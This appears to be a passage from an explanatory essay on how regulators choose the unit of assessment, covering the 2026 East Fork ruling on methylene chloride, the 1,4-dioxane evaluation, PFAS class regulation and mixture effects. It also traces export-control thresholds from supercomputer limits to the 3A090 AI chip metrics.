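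### East Fork Enterprises v. EPA

Two companies, East Fork Enterprises and Epic Paint, and a trade association, the American Chemistry Council, challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit because they thought it was too strict. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, also challenged it there because it wanted the rule stricter.

The EPA at first defended its rule, but after the change of administration it stopped defending the single verdict and the assumption about equipment. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reports that the agency told the court this in May 2025, three weeks before oral argument. At the hearing, the judges asked about the policies the agency had stopped defending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025). The court therefore decided the question of the unit without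 hearing the EPA argue for its own choice, though it had the agency's earlier brief and others from outside parties.

On 15 September 2026 the judges ruled unanimously for the industry petitioners. They vacated (cancelled) the rule and the 2022 finding of unreasonable risk, denied the Sierra Club's petition and sent the matter back to the EPA. According to Jones, they held that the act required the agency to evaluate each condition of use and did not permit one broad conclusion about the substance. The agency must connect its evidence of unreasonable risk to the particular use it wants to restrict. The judges also relied on the words "to the extent necessary". In their view the EPA had come too close to blanket bans or near-zero exposure without showing that these were necessary for each use it targeted.

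The EPA had assumed that workers do not use protective equipment, because OSHA's rules do not protect everyone, such as the self-employed, and because some employers break them. The judges held that the agency lacked substantial evidence for this assumption, and that the assumption conflicted with its past practice and with OSHA's standards. Under the ruling, the EPA can still find that workers in a given trade go without respirators if it has evidence.

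The risk of stripping a bathtub depends on whether the worker wears a respirator, so an evaluator has to decide whether the unit of analysis includes the respirator. Including it makes the verdict depend on people continuing to wear it, while excluding it may lead the evaluator to condemn a job that most firms already do safely. An evaluator of AI likewise has to decide whether a model's safeguards are part of what is being judged.

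The court's third complaint was about how the EPA had assessed the risk. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, describes the judges as sharply critical of the assessment. They found the analysis arbitrary and inconsistent with the act's requirement to use the best available science. They also held that the agency cannot dismiss information in its own files without robust justification.

The judges would probably have struck down the rule even if they had accepted the EPA's choice to assess the chemical as a whole, because they rejected so much of the agency's evidence. The case is therefore not a clear victory for assessing each use separately. Separate assessment also doesn't necessarily produce a mild rule. The EPA assessed uses separately in 2020 and still found unreasonable risk in 47 of them, more than the 40 it later banned. The criticism of its methods may take the agency the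 most time to address, since a new set of separate verdicts would need better evidence too.

Courts can also demand evidence for lenient rules. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reports that the Ninth Circuit sent back the EPA's rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because the agency lacked substantial evidence for not regulating certain exposure pathways.

### Why exposures might be added together

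Several states supported the 2024 rule in a brief arguing that the EPA had properly considered the risks of methylene chloride as a whole (Vermont Attorney General's Office, 2025). The best reason for judging a chemical this way is that people can be exposed to it through several uses at once. A furniture restorer might strip chairs with one product that contains it, glue them with another, and live near a factory that releases it.

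Suppose, with invented numbers, that a daily dose of up to 100 units does no harm, and that the restorer gets 40 from stripping, 40 from gluing and 40 from the factory. An evaluator who judges each use separately would find all three safe, even though the restorer's total of 120 is above the safe limit. In the earlier formula, this harm is an interaction effect, because none of the three uses would cause it alone.

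An evaluator can miss cancer risk in a different way. Regulators commonly assume that this risk rises in proportion to the dose, even at very low doses. Under that assumption, three small risks add up, and there is no interaction to overlook. But if the evaluator records only whether each risk falls below a benchmark, all three count as zero, and so does their sum.

An evaluator could keep separate verdicts and still count the other exposures by asking whether each use is safe for someone who already gets 80 units from elsewhere. The 2017 National Academies committee wanted the FDA to judge new opioids in much this way, each as an addition to a market already full of them. For the restorer, though, all three uses fail this test, and banning all three would go too far, since ending any one brings the total down to 80. Somebody has to compare the three and decide which is least worth keeping,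 and under TSCA that comparison belongs to the second stage, where benefits count.

This argument has a limit, because no one is exposed to all 53 uses of methylene chloride. If a laboratory technician in Ohio and a furniture restorer in Texas are each exposed only through their own work, adding their exposures together doesn't measure the risk to either. Exposures need to be added up for each person, and a regulator can reach a verdict on the whole chemical without doing that, as the EPA did for methylene chloride in 2022. Even a careful total for one chemical would omit whatever else the restorer breathes in, including other solvents with similar effects.

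### Why uses might be kept apart

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of Amici Curiae* supported the companies, arguing that the whole-chemical approach overstates risk and ignores practices that reduce it. A factory that turns methylene chloride into refrigerant in sealed equipment has little in common with a contractor who pours it onto a bathtub. An EPA announcement that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk covers both, and the factory's customers, insurers and neighbours may react without reading which uses it was based on.

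They may also push the factory towards something worse. When workplace rules on methylene chloride became stricter, some American makers of foam cushions switched from glues containing it to glues based on 1-bromopropane, which damaged workers' nerves. The EPA still owed a final rule on 1-bromopropane in mid-2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond. Separate verdicts for each use would not have prevented this substitution, because an evaluator can examine all 53 uses of one solvent without learning anything about its replacement. But they might keep firms from abandoning a solvent in uses where it does little harm.

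The Chamber's side also has the advantage on remedies, but it is smaller than it may seem. A single verdict did not force a uniform ban, since the EPA's 2024 restrictions varied by use. The disagreement is about the burden of proof. Once the agency had condemned the chemical as a whole, it could restrict a particular use without showing that this use was dangerous enough on its own. Critics say that bypasses the law, and the court agreed.

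Sometimes, however, the effective place to intervene is a use that poses little risk itself. Shipping a sealed drum of solvent to a shop is almost riskless, but stopping the shipment is much easier than inspecting every garage where a customer might open a can. A regulator can stop the shipment only if it may restrict activities that lead to danger later, as well as those that are dangerous in themselves. The act's reference to combinations of activities gives some support for this broader approach.

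### What the first evaluation of 1,4-dioxane left out

Evaluators can miss a lot before they choose between one verdict per chemical and one per use. The solvent 1,4-dioxane also forms as an unintended byproduct when manufacturers make some detergent ingredients and PET, the plastic in drinks bottles. It mixes completely with water, ordinary treatment plants remove little of it, and the EPA considers it likely to cause cancer.

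In its December 2020 evaluation, the EPA found that several industrial uses put workers at unreasonable risk, but it found no such risk to the general public. It had not examined drinking water, reasoning that other environmental laws could deal with it. It had examined traces of the by-product in some consumer goods, such as dish soap, but not the workers in plants where the by-product forms or the waste water leaving those plants. The EPA had also ruled on each use separately, which the State attorneys general (2023) called improper in their comments on a draft of its revision.

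The EPA finished that revision, a supplement to the evaluation, in November 2024. The agency now counted drinking water and a much wider range of by-product sources, and concluded that 1,4-dioxane presents an unreasonable risk to health. The people at risk included those whose drinking water comes from rivers and lakes where factories discharge the chemical, including factories that produce it only as a by-product. The agency also modelled rivers that receive both factory discharges and what homes and businesses wash down the drain.

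The public was already drinking this water in 2020. The EPA found the harm later because it measured more. It also switched to a single verdict in the supplement, but it could have examined waste water from plastics plants in 2020 and given that activity its own verdict.

Still, a list of uses makes both omissions easier. The 1,4-dioxane in detergent is a by-product that nobody uses, so an evaluator who starts by asking what people do with the chemical may overlook it. The act's definition of a condition of use is broad enough to cover by-products, because it includes known and reasonably foreseen circumstances as well as intended ones. River water is harder to fit into the list. When several factories and a city's drains empty into the same river, a person who drinks from it gets one combined dose, and dividing that dose among the upstream uses requires a further calculation.

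### Three versions of the procedure

The EPA also has a general regulation, the framework rule, on how to carry out risk evaluations, and it has changed with the administration. The 2017 version provided for a determination on each condition of use. Environmental groups challenged this provision, but in 2019 the Ninth Circuit declined to rule on it because the harm they feared was still too speculative. The agency followed the provision in 2020 for both methylene chloride and 1,4-dioxane.

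In May 2024 the EPA adopted a second version, which required evaluators to make a single determination for each chemical, cover all its conditions of use, and not assume that workers wear protective equipment. The agency had already made a single determination for methylene chloride.

In September 2025 the EPA proposed a third version, under which it would go back to a separate verdict for each use and could take protective equipment into account. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) explains that the agency could also leave out particular conditions of use, and exposures that it thinks unlikely to result in unreasonable risk. The power to leave these out matters at least as much as the choice of unit. Someone has to evaluate an exposure at least roughly to know that it is unlikely to be dangerous, and several exposures that each look negligible can be dangerous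 together. In 2020 the agency left drinking water out of its 1,4-dioxane evaluation for a different reason, but the evaluation likewise couldn't show any risk from that exposure.

The EPA planned to publish the final rule in April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, but it is unclear whether it did. On 19 August 2026 it released a draft evaluation of another chemical, ethylene dibromide. The title of Bergeson (2026), *EPA Draft TSCA Risk Evaluation of Ethylene Dibromide Identifies Significant Contributions*, refers to "contributions to unreasonable risk", the language the agency has used when several uses count toward one verdict on a chemical. That suggests the EPA was still using the single determination a month before the court rejected it, although the wording alone does not prove it.

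The Fifth Circuit cancelled the finding and the rule for one solvent, and courts elsewhere may read the act differently. As of mid-2026, Beveridge & Diamond count fourteen more chemicals for which the act requires the EPA to propose restrictions. For each one, the agency must now choose between defending a finding about the whole chemical in court and gathering evidence on every use it wants to restrict.

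## PFAS: judging substances one at a time or as a class

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are thousands of chemicals, many with several uses each, whereas methylene chloride is a single chemical with many uses. Regulators therefore first have to decide whether to judge PFAS singly, in groups or all at once. The European Commission's *PFAS pollution* explains that all PFAS contain carbon-fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in organic chemistry, and do not break down easily in the environment. Manufacturers have made PFAS since the 1940s because the chemicals repel water and grease and withstand heat. They are used in raincoats, frying pans, firefighting foam, computer chips and medical devices.

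The same stability makes PFAS a problem. Huppe (2026) reports in *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'* that PFAS can stay in soil and water for decades and accumulate in the body, and that studies have linked certain PFAS to cancer, infertility and hormonal disorders. Huppe puts the associated healthcare costs in Europe at €52 billion to €84 billion a year. Like the total for opioid deaths, that figure covers the whole class, so it cannot be used to judge any one substance.

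### How many PFAS there are

The broadest definition of PFAS in common use comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which in 2021 included almost any chemical with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom in a CF₃ or CF₂ group. *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) in PubChem* (Schymanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than seven million structures in a public chemical database fit this definition. Nobody sells most of these chemicals, which are in the database because someone once described them, often in a patent.

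The EPA chose a narrower definition for a 2023 rule that requires companies to report on the PFAS they have made or imported. A chemical has to match one of three structures, the simplest of which has two neighbouring carbon atoms that both carry fluorine. Fluoxetine, the antidepressant sold as Prozac, has a single CF₃ group attached to a ring, so it is a PFAS under the OECD's definition but not under the EPA's.

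The number of PFAS also depends on whether the count includes chemicals that aren't on the market. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) puts the number of PFAS at about 10,000, of which companies make and use more than 1,400. CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* says that the EU's proposed restriction covers around 14,000. The count of PFAS in use is the best guide to what people are exposed to now. But a class rule is partly meant to cover chemicals that nobody sells yet, as the US law on fentanyl-related substances does, so the millions of unused structures are relevant too.

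### From PFOA to GenX

PFOA is a chemical with a chain of eight carbon atoms, which DuPont used from 1951 to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 1961 the company's toxicologists had found that it enlarged the livers of laboratory animals. In 1984 DuPont found PFOA in tap water near the plant. The public learned little of this until a farmer whose cattle were dying sued the company in 1999. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the EPA's allegations that it had withheld information. A panel of epidemiologists then studied about 69,000 people who lived around the plant, and by 2012 had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

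In 2006 the EPA persuaded DuPont and seven other companies to stop making and using PFOA and certain close relatives by 2015. DuPont replaced the PFOA it used to make Teflon with HFPO-DA, better known by the trade name GenX. HFPO-DA has six carbon atoms instead of PFOA's eight, and an oxygen atom interrupts the chain. Animals excrete it much faster than PFOA.

In January 2009 the EPA let DuPont make GenX under an order that required the company to capture 99 per cent of its emissions from the new process and run more tests. The agency was concerned, based partly on data about PFOA and similar chemicals, that GenX would persist in the environment and could be toxic. In 2013, when DuPont was already using GenX commercially, it sent the EPA the results of a two-year study in which rats on the higher doses developed tumours of the liver, pancreas and testicles.

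The order also did not cover the same compound when it was released as a by-product of another process, as it had been at DuPont's plant in Fayetteville, North Carolina, since about 1980. *Legacy and Emerging Perfluoroalkyl Substances Are Important Drinking Water Contaminants* (Sun, Arevalo and colleagues, 2016) reported an average of 631 parts per trillion downstream, in river water that a utility serving Wilmington treated for drinking. When the local newspaper reported this in June 2017, state officials first estimated that about 71,000 parts per trillion would be safe. A month later they lowered the figure to 140. In 2024 the EPA set a national limit of 10.

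Fifteen years passed between the order and a limit on GenX in drinking water. The EPA had asked companies to give up PFOA because of evidence about that chemical, and it could not hold GenX to the same standard until there was similar evidence about GenX. Chemists call this kind of replacement a regrettable substitution.

It is less clear that the swap made people worse off. The EPA publishes reference doses for some chemicals, which estimate how much a person can take in each day over a lifetime without appreciable risk. In 2016 the reference dose for PFOA was 20 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. In 2021 the EPA set the dose for GenX at 3, which made the replacement look about seven times as potent as the original. Then in 2024 it cut the dose for PFOA to 0.03, based on studies of people, and PFOA again looked far worse. GenX was probably better than continuing to use PFOA, but a poor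 choice compared with capturing nearly all emissions or avoiding PFAS where possible. Reviewing one substance at a time does not require anyone to consider those alternatives.

### The case for a single class

*Scientific Basis for Managing PFAS as a Chemical Class* (Kwiatkowski et al., 2020) argues that regulators should manage all PFAS together because of their extreme persistence, potential to accumulate, and known or suspected harms. Many PFAS partly break down, but usually into other PFAS that do not.

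Persistence matters even when nobody has shown that a substance is toxic. Suppose factories release an amount $E$ of a chemical every year, and a fraction $k$ of whatever is in the environment breaks down each year. The total then rises until the yearly loss equals the yearly release, at

$$S = \frac{E}{k}$$

Suppose two chemicals are each released at 10 tonnes a year. If half the stock of the first breaks down annually, its total levels off at 20 tonnes. If only a thousandth of the second breaks down annually, its total keeps rising for centuries, towards 10,000 tonnes. A regulator who discovers a harm late can stop production of the first and see most of it disappear within a few years, but nearly all of the second would still be there.

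The other main argument for regulating PFAS as a class is that if each one takes as long to assess as GenX did, companies can introduce new ones faster than regulators can assess them. A class rule also removes a perverse incentive, since under separate review an unstudied substance faces fewer restrictions than one with a known hazard.

### Where the members differ

PFAS differ widely in how long they stay in the body. PFHxS, which has six carbon atoms, takes more than five years to fall by half in human blood, while its four-carbon relative PFBS takes about a month. They also differ in potency. The EPA's health-based level for PFBS in drinking water is 2,000 parts per trillion, 200 times its level for PFHxS.

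*Grouping of PFAS for human health risk assessment* (Anderson, Brecher and colleagues, 2022) reports the views of a panel of scientists on whether to treat PFAS as a class. Most thought that, when estimating health risks, assessors should not put all PFAS in one group, and that persistence alone was not a sufficient reason to group them. The toxicologist Jamie DeWitt is an author of both this paper and the one by Kwiatkowski and colleagues. The positions are compatible because this paper is about grouping PFAS to measure risk, while the other is about grouping them to regulate them. Someone can think that two chemicals have very different toxicity and still want a single rule to limit both.

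Fluoropolymers, which are very long molecules such as PTFE, the material in Teflon, are the hardest case. Manufacturers argue that PTFE is too large to enter a cell and does not dissolve in water, so it has almost nothing in common with PFOA except its carbon-fluorine bonds. Surgeons use PTFE for artificial blood vessels because the body tolerates it well.

That argument is sound for the finished material. But DuPont used PFOA and then GenX to make fluoropolymers, so making PTFE exposed people near its plants to these chemicals. *Are Fluoropolymers Really of Low Concern* (Lohmann, Cousins and colleagues, 2020) argues that regulators should count production and disposal as well as use. PTFE looks excellent if the unit is the blood vessel in a patient, but if the unit is PTFE from factory to incinerator, the verdict depends on what the factory releases, and a cleaner process could change it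 without any change to the material. Other polymers carry PFAS as side chains, which can break off over time, so even "polymers" is too broad a category for an exemption.

Medicines raise a similar problem. A patient who takes fluoxetine gets a benefit that no other PFAS can supply, in a dose that drug regulators have reviewed. But they reviewed it for its effects on the patient and gave little or no weight to the residues it leaves in rivers.

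### Choosing a group: the flame-retardant study

Regulators can also assess groups of chemicals larger than a single substance but smaller than the whole class. The most careful procedure for choosing such a group was developed for a different family, organohalogen flame retardants, which contain bromine, chlorine or another halogen bonded to carbon. In 2015 consumer and health groups asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban all additive uses of the family in children's products, furniture, mattresses and electronics casings. The commission asked the National Academies whether science supported treating the chemicals as a class. The resulting report, *A Class Approach to Hazard Assessment of Organohalogen Flame Retardants* (2019), rejected a single class and proposed 14 subclasses. Its method works roughly as follows.

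1. List the members. The committee gathered about 160 flame retardants from existing inventories.
2. Check whether the whole list hangs together. The committee compared chemical structures, physical properties and predicted biological activity, and found too much variety for one hazard assessment.
3. Divide the list by structural features that are likely to matter biologically. One subclass consists of organophosphates, for example, and another of diphenyl ethers. The committee wanted each subclass to be as broad as the science allowed, because very narrow ones would bring back the problem of judging chemicals one by one.
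4. Collect the evidence on every member of a subclass, including studies of people, animals and cells. Close chemical relatives outside the list can help where the members themselves have few data.
5. Compare the results. If the members that researchers have tested behave alike, extend the conclusion to those they have not. If the results conflict, look for a reason and consider redrawing the subclass. If there is no evidence at all, order tests on members chosen to represent the rest.

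The fifth step lets evidence about one chemical count against another before anyone is exposed to the second. It also allows the grouping to be corrected, unlike a definition written into a statute.

The committee was assessing hazard, so it grouped chemicals by their likely effects in the body. Someone worried about persistence would group them by how they break down, and might find that one large class passes the second step easily. The result for flame retardants therefore doesn't determine whether PFAS should be judged as a class, but it suggests that anyone proposing a class should name the property its members share and check that the decision depends on that property.

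Regulators have begun to sort PFAS into groups of intermediate size. In 2021 the EPA divided about 6,500 of them into 70 structural categories so it could order tests on representative substances. In Europe, Générations Futures' *PFAS* (2026) reports that a new EU regulation lists perfluorocarboxylic acids with chains of 9 to 21 carbon atoms together as persistent organic pollutants. PFOA is the eight-carbon member of the same series, so the listing covers its nearest longer-chain substitutes. The listing does not cover GenX, which has an oxygen atom in its chain.

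### Small doses that act together

Assessing substances one at a time can fail even if every verdict is right. Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp demonstrated this in *Something from "Nothing"* (2002), an experiment on eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, which manufacturers use in plastics, and genistein, which occurs in soya. They tested the chemicals on yeast that carried the human oestrogen receptor and changed colour measurably when a chemical activated it.

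The researchers first tested each of the eight chemicals alone at a range of concentrations. For each one, they estimated the concentration that would produce 1 per cent of the maximum effect and the highest concentration that had no statistically detectable effect. They then mixed all eight in amounts adjusted for potency, so that no single chemical could dominate, and diluted the mixture until every chemical was well below both of its thresholds. The mixture still had a substantial effect.

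One might expect eight effects of less than 1 per cent to add up to less than 8 per cent. That method clearly underestimated the result. The rule that predicted it well, concentration addition, adds doses instead of effects. A mixture produces effect $x$ when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i}{EC_{x,i}} = 1$$

where $c_i$ is the concentration of chemical $i$ in the mixture and $EC_{x,i}$ is the concentration at which it would produce effect $x$ alone. Eight chemicals, each at half the concentration that gives a 1 per cent effect, behave like one chemical at four times that concentration. Because the response to such chemicals rises steeply at first, four times the dose can have much more than four times the effect.

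Yeast cells are very different from people, and the researchers chose chemicals that act on the same receptor. In real mixtures, one or two chemicals may also cause most of the effect. But the experiment shows that we can't assume doses without visible effects are safe to ignore. Single exposures to several similar chemicals add up in the same way as the restorer's three exposures to one solvent in the methylene chloride example.

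Regulators apply it through a hazard index. They divide a person's exposure to each chemical by the acceptable exposure and add up the results. A total above 1 is cause for concern. *TX Assn of Manufacturers v. CPSC* (Owen, 2021) describes how an expert panel did this for phthalates, which soften plastic and can suppress testosterone. The panel found totals above 1 in up to 10 per cent of pregnant women and 5 per cent of infants. It advised the Consumer Product Safety Commission to lift interim bans on two phthalates that did not contribute to the total and to ban five others from toys and child care products.

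Newer data then showed that about 99 per cent of women of reproductive age were at or below 1, and most studies found that food, not toys, was the main source of exposure. The commission still voted three to two to ban the five, reasoning that infants' exposures were generally two to three times higher than adults'. The court found procedural errors and sent the rule back. The panel had measured a mixture from all sources, but the commission could control only toys and child care products, so the ban could remove only part of the exposure that had justified it.

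### US rules for named substances

US federal limits on PFAS in drinking water combine both approaches. MG+M The Law Firm's *DC Panel Puts the Brakes on EPA's Attempt to Undo PFAS MCLs* describes the EPA's April 2024 rule, which names six substances. The rule limits PFOA and PFOS to 4 parts per trillion each, and GenX, PFHxS and PFNA to 10 parts per trillion each. It also sets a maximum hazard index of 1 for any mixture of GenX, PFHxS, PFNA and PFBS.

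In the index, the EPA divides the level of PFBS by 2,000 and the levels of the other three by 10. Water with 6 parts per trillion of GenX and 6 of PFHxS meets both individual limits but scores 1.2 and breaks the rule. Such an index partly answers the objection that PFAS differ in toxicity, because it can group chemicals without treating them as equally dangerous. But it needs a separate toxicity figure for every chemical in the group, and the EPA has such figures for only a few PFAS.

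In September 2025 the EPA said it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but wanted the court to cancel the limits for the other four, including GenX. It argued that it had improperly combined two steps of the procedure and so cut short public comment. US law forbids the agency to weaken a drinking-water limit once it is set, but a court can cancel one as if it had never existed. In January 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to cancel the limits without a full hearing, so they stayed in force while the case continued. If the EPA wins, federal law will limit PFOA in tap water but not GenX, the chemical that replaced it.

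The same court upheld another rule on named substances on 18 August 2026. Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* explains that the EPA had listed the two as hazardous substances under the law on contaminated sites, a listing that helps it and others recover cleanup costs. The law covers substances that "may present substantial danger", and the judges held that this requires a real and serious risk but not certainty. The industry groups that sued did not dispute that PFOA and PFOS may pose such a risk, but they could easily have disputed it for an untested PFAS.

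The EPA does treat PFAS as a class when it is only collecting information. Its 2023 reporting rule covers every substance that fits at least one of the three structures, and the agency does not have to show that any of them is harmful. But *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* (Bergeson, 2026) recounts that companies expected to spend nearly a billion dollars on compliance, and that two administrations have repeatedly postponed the reporting period. In November 2025 the agency proposed to exempt imported articles, impurities and by-products, among other things, even though GenX reached the Cape Fear River as a by-product for decades.

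### The EU's restriction on the whole class

In 2023, authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed that the EU ban the manufacture, sale and use of PFAS as a class, except for a few subgroups that break down completely. The proposal would then exempt particular uses, most of them for a limited time. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) gave the proposal to two committees, one for risk and one for costs and benefits.

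The risk committee adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026. According to Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*, the committee confirmed that the risks warrant restricting the whole group. CDX's *EU PFAS Restriction* (2026) reports that the committee treats PFAS as having no safe threshold, so it considers any release potentially harmful. The committee can therefore judge thousands of substances without a toxicity figure for each, which the American hazard index requires. This approach also treats PFBS and PFOA alike at this stage, so any differences in treatment come only from the exemptions.

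The exemptions apply to particular uses, so the same PFAS could be legal in a heart valve and illegal in a raincoat. The EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride also distinguished between conditions of use. Under the EU approach, though, the whole class is banned by default and each exemption has to be justified. The risk committee wanted conditions even on exempt uses. According to CMS, these include management plans for each site, consumer labels and emissions reports to ECHA.

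Both committees were stricter than the countries that wrote the proposal. Covington's *ECHA launches a new public consultation on a proposed universal ban* (2026) says the committees recommended removing or sharply reducing many of the exemptions, which could affect medicines, medical devices and cosmetics. EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026) reports that environmental groups also wanted few exemptions, all with strict time limits.

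Exemptions by use depend on good evidence about each use, and the committees did not examine all uses equally closely. Slides from ECHA (2026) list eight sectors that the committees took into account but did not evaluate in detail, including seals, machinery, technical textiles and "other medical applications". A seal that costs very little may be the only thing that keeps a corrosive liquid inside a pump, so wrongly refusing an exemption could do far more harm than the seal's price suggests. Keeping an exemption because evidence is lacking can also do harm, since any PFAS that escape in the meantime will stay in the environment.

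According to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*, the committee on costs and benefits adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. That was almost five and a half years after the formal process began. Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026) describes the outcome as support for a ban with specific exceptions. The European Commission now has to draft the legislation, expected in early 2027 according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026), and the member states will vote on it. Until the legislation takes effect, the EU too will regulate PFAS by name or in small groups. The Court of Auditors found that many PFAS remain unregulated and that a third of member states carry out no checks to enforce the restrictions already in chemicals law.

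## Export control lists: technical thresholds from supercomputers to AI chips

Export controls also sort goods into groups, but governments usually set the boundaries by measurement. A substance is a PFAS because of its structure, whereas a computer has at times needed a US export licence because it could perform more than a certain number of operations per second. Exporters can check a threshold like that before shipping. But the threshold applies to each item separately, so buyers can often match the capability of a controlled item by combining several that fall below it.

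### How a control list works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each entry describes an item by its technical parameters and gives it an Export Control Classification Number. In 3A090, the number for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. A D would mean software, and an E technology, such as designs. The entry also gives the reasons for control, such as "regional stability", and the exporter checks these against the destination to see whether the shipment needs a licence. Officials then grant or refuse the licence, sometimes starting from a presumption of denial.

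Governments also use end-use controls, which require a licence because of the buyer's purpose or identity, even for an item below every threshold. Unlike a threshold, an end-use control can distinguish a weather bureau from a missile laboratory in the same country, but only if the seller can find out what the buyer is really doing.

Neither method requires anyone to assess the item's benefits. The table FDA reviewers use has a row for benefits, but an entry on a control list contains only parameters and reasons for control. Officials consider benefits when they choose the threshold, and then mostly benefits to the exporting country. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, describes US policy on computers as balancing the economic interest in exports against the security interest in keeping a military advantage. Under a law passed in the late 1990s, the president had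 to justify each higher limit by reporting on the availability of such computers from other countries, their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on US security. The law did not require an estimate of the benefits to people in other countries, such as better weather forecasts in India.

### Supercomputers and clusters

Before the 1990s there were only a few supercomputers, almost all American, so it made sense to control individual machines. The Commerce Department measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows how fast the limit rose, using figures from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). From 1996 on, the limits are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

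| Date announced or introduced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. By 2004 new desktops could perform 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 rule.

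The case for each increase was largely about marginal risk. If a buyer could get an equally fast machine elsewhere, an American refusal would cost sales without improving security. In August 2000 the government chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected to sell eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS widely by early 2001. That forecast concerned availability and did not address what buyers could do with the machines. An earlier study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the GAO found only 22 applications in the president's report. The GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again noted that the justification for a higher limit focused on availability.

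The GAO's most damaging finding in 2000 was that the limit applied to individual computers rather than to the clusters people could build from them. People had linked readily available computers, none of which needed a licence, into clusters that performed up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. One was at a research centre in India, a country subject to that limit. The GAO concluded that controls on individual machines could not keep high-performance computing from the countries they were meant to restrict.

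But a cluster was not a perfect substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told the GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without special software, people had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that some battlefield systems worked better on one large machine because they had to take in data from many sources at once. So the limit may still have hindered some military users.

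The GAO collected twelve ideas for improving the system. One was to count processors instead of operations, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. Another was to rate a computer by its performance when fully upgraded. Under the existing rule, a machine with four processor slots could be exported with one slot filled, and the buyer could add three more processors later. Rating it as a four-processor machine would have closed that gap, but the buyer could still have linked it to other machines. The government could also have raised the limit to the performance that clusters could achieve, which would have made the rule consistent but removed most of the control.

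Even a whole cluster is sometimes too small a unit. Simulating a nuclear explosion takes computing power and data from real tests, which the few countries that have tested weapons guard closely. For a country that already has the data, a faster computer can replace some tests and help conceal its progress. The danger depends on the combination of computer and data, so the same computer can be much more dangerous in one country than in another.

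The US government tried to take the buyer into account. From 1996, sales to military buyers in China or Russia needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS, while sales to civilian buyers needed one only above 7,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) explains that exporters had to work out for themselves whether a buyer was military or civilian. In 1997 several computers went without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Checking computers after delivery was also difficult. China did not allow American inspections until 1998, and by January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700. The government had already dropped the distinction between military and civilian buyers in 2000.

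### From one chip to the data centre

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced limits on AI chips sold to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the limits on the grounds that China was using advanced computing to design weapons and monitor its citizens, and that China's policy of combining civilian and military research made it hard to tell which items were for restricted uses. A threshold that covers every buyer in the country removes the need to make that distinction, but it also restricts buyers who would do no harm.

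The new entry, 3A090, set two main tests, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both. The first was processing performance. The second was a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips (ArentFox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so this rate affects how well a chip works in a cluster. The bureau still controlled individual chips, but it chose the second test with clusters in mind.

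Nvidia's A100 chip met both tests. The company responded with the A800, which had the same processing performance but a transfer rate of only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of its faster H100, called the H800. Chinese customers could buy the A800 and H800 without a licence.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the transfer rate and added a measure called performance density. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explains that the changes were meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones. The entry now uses total processing performance (TPP) and performance density (PD):

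$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b \qquad\qquad \text{PD} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{A}$$

$M$ is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and $b$ is the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. $A$ is the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

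| Category | TPP | PD |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The A800 can perform 156 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Its area is 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.04. The chip therefore meets both tests for the stricter category.

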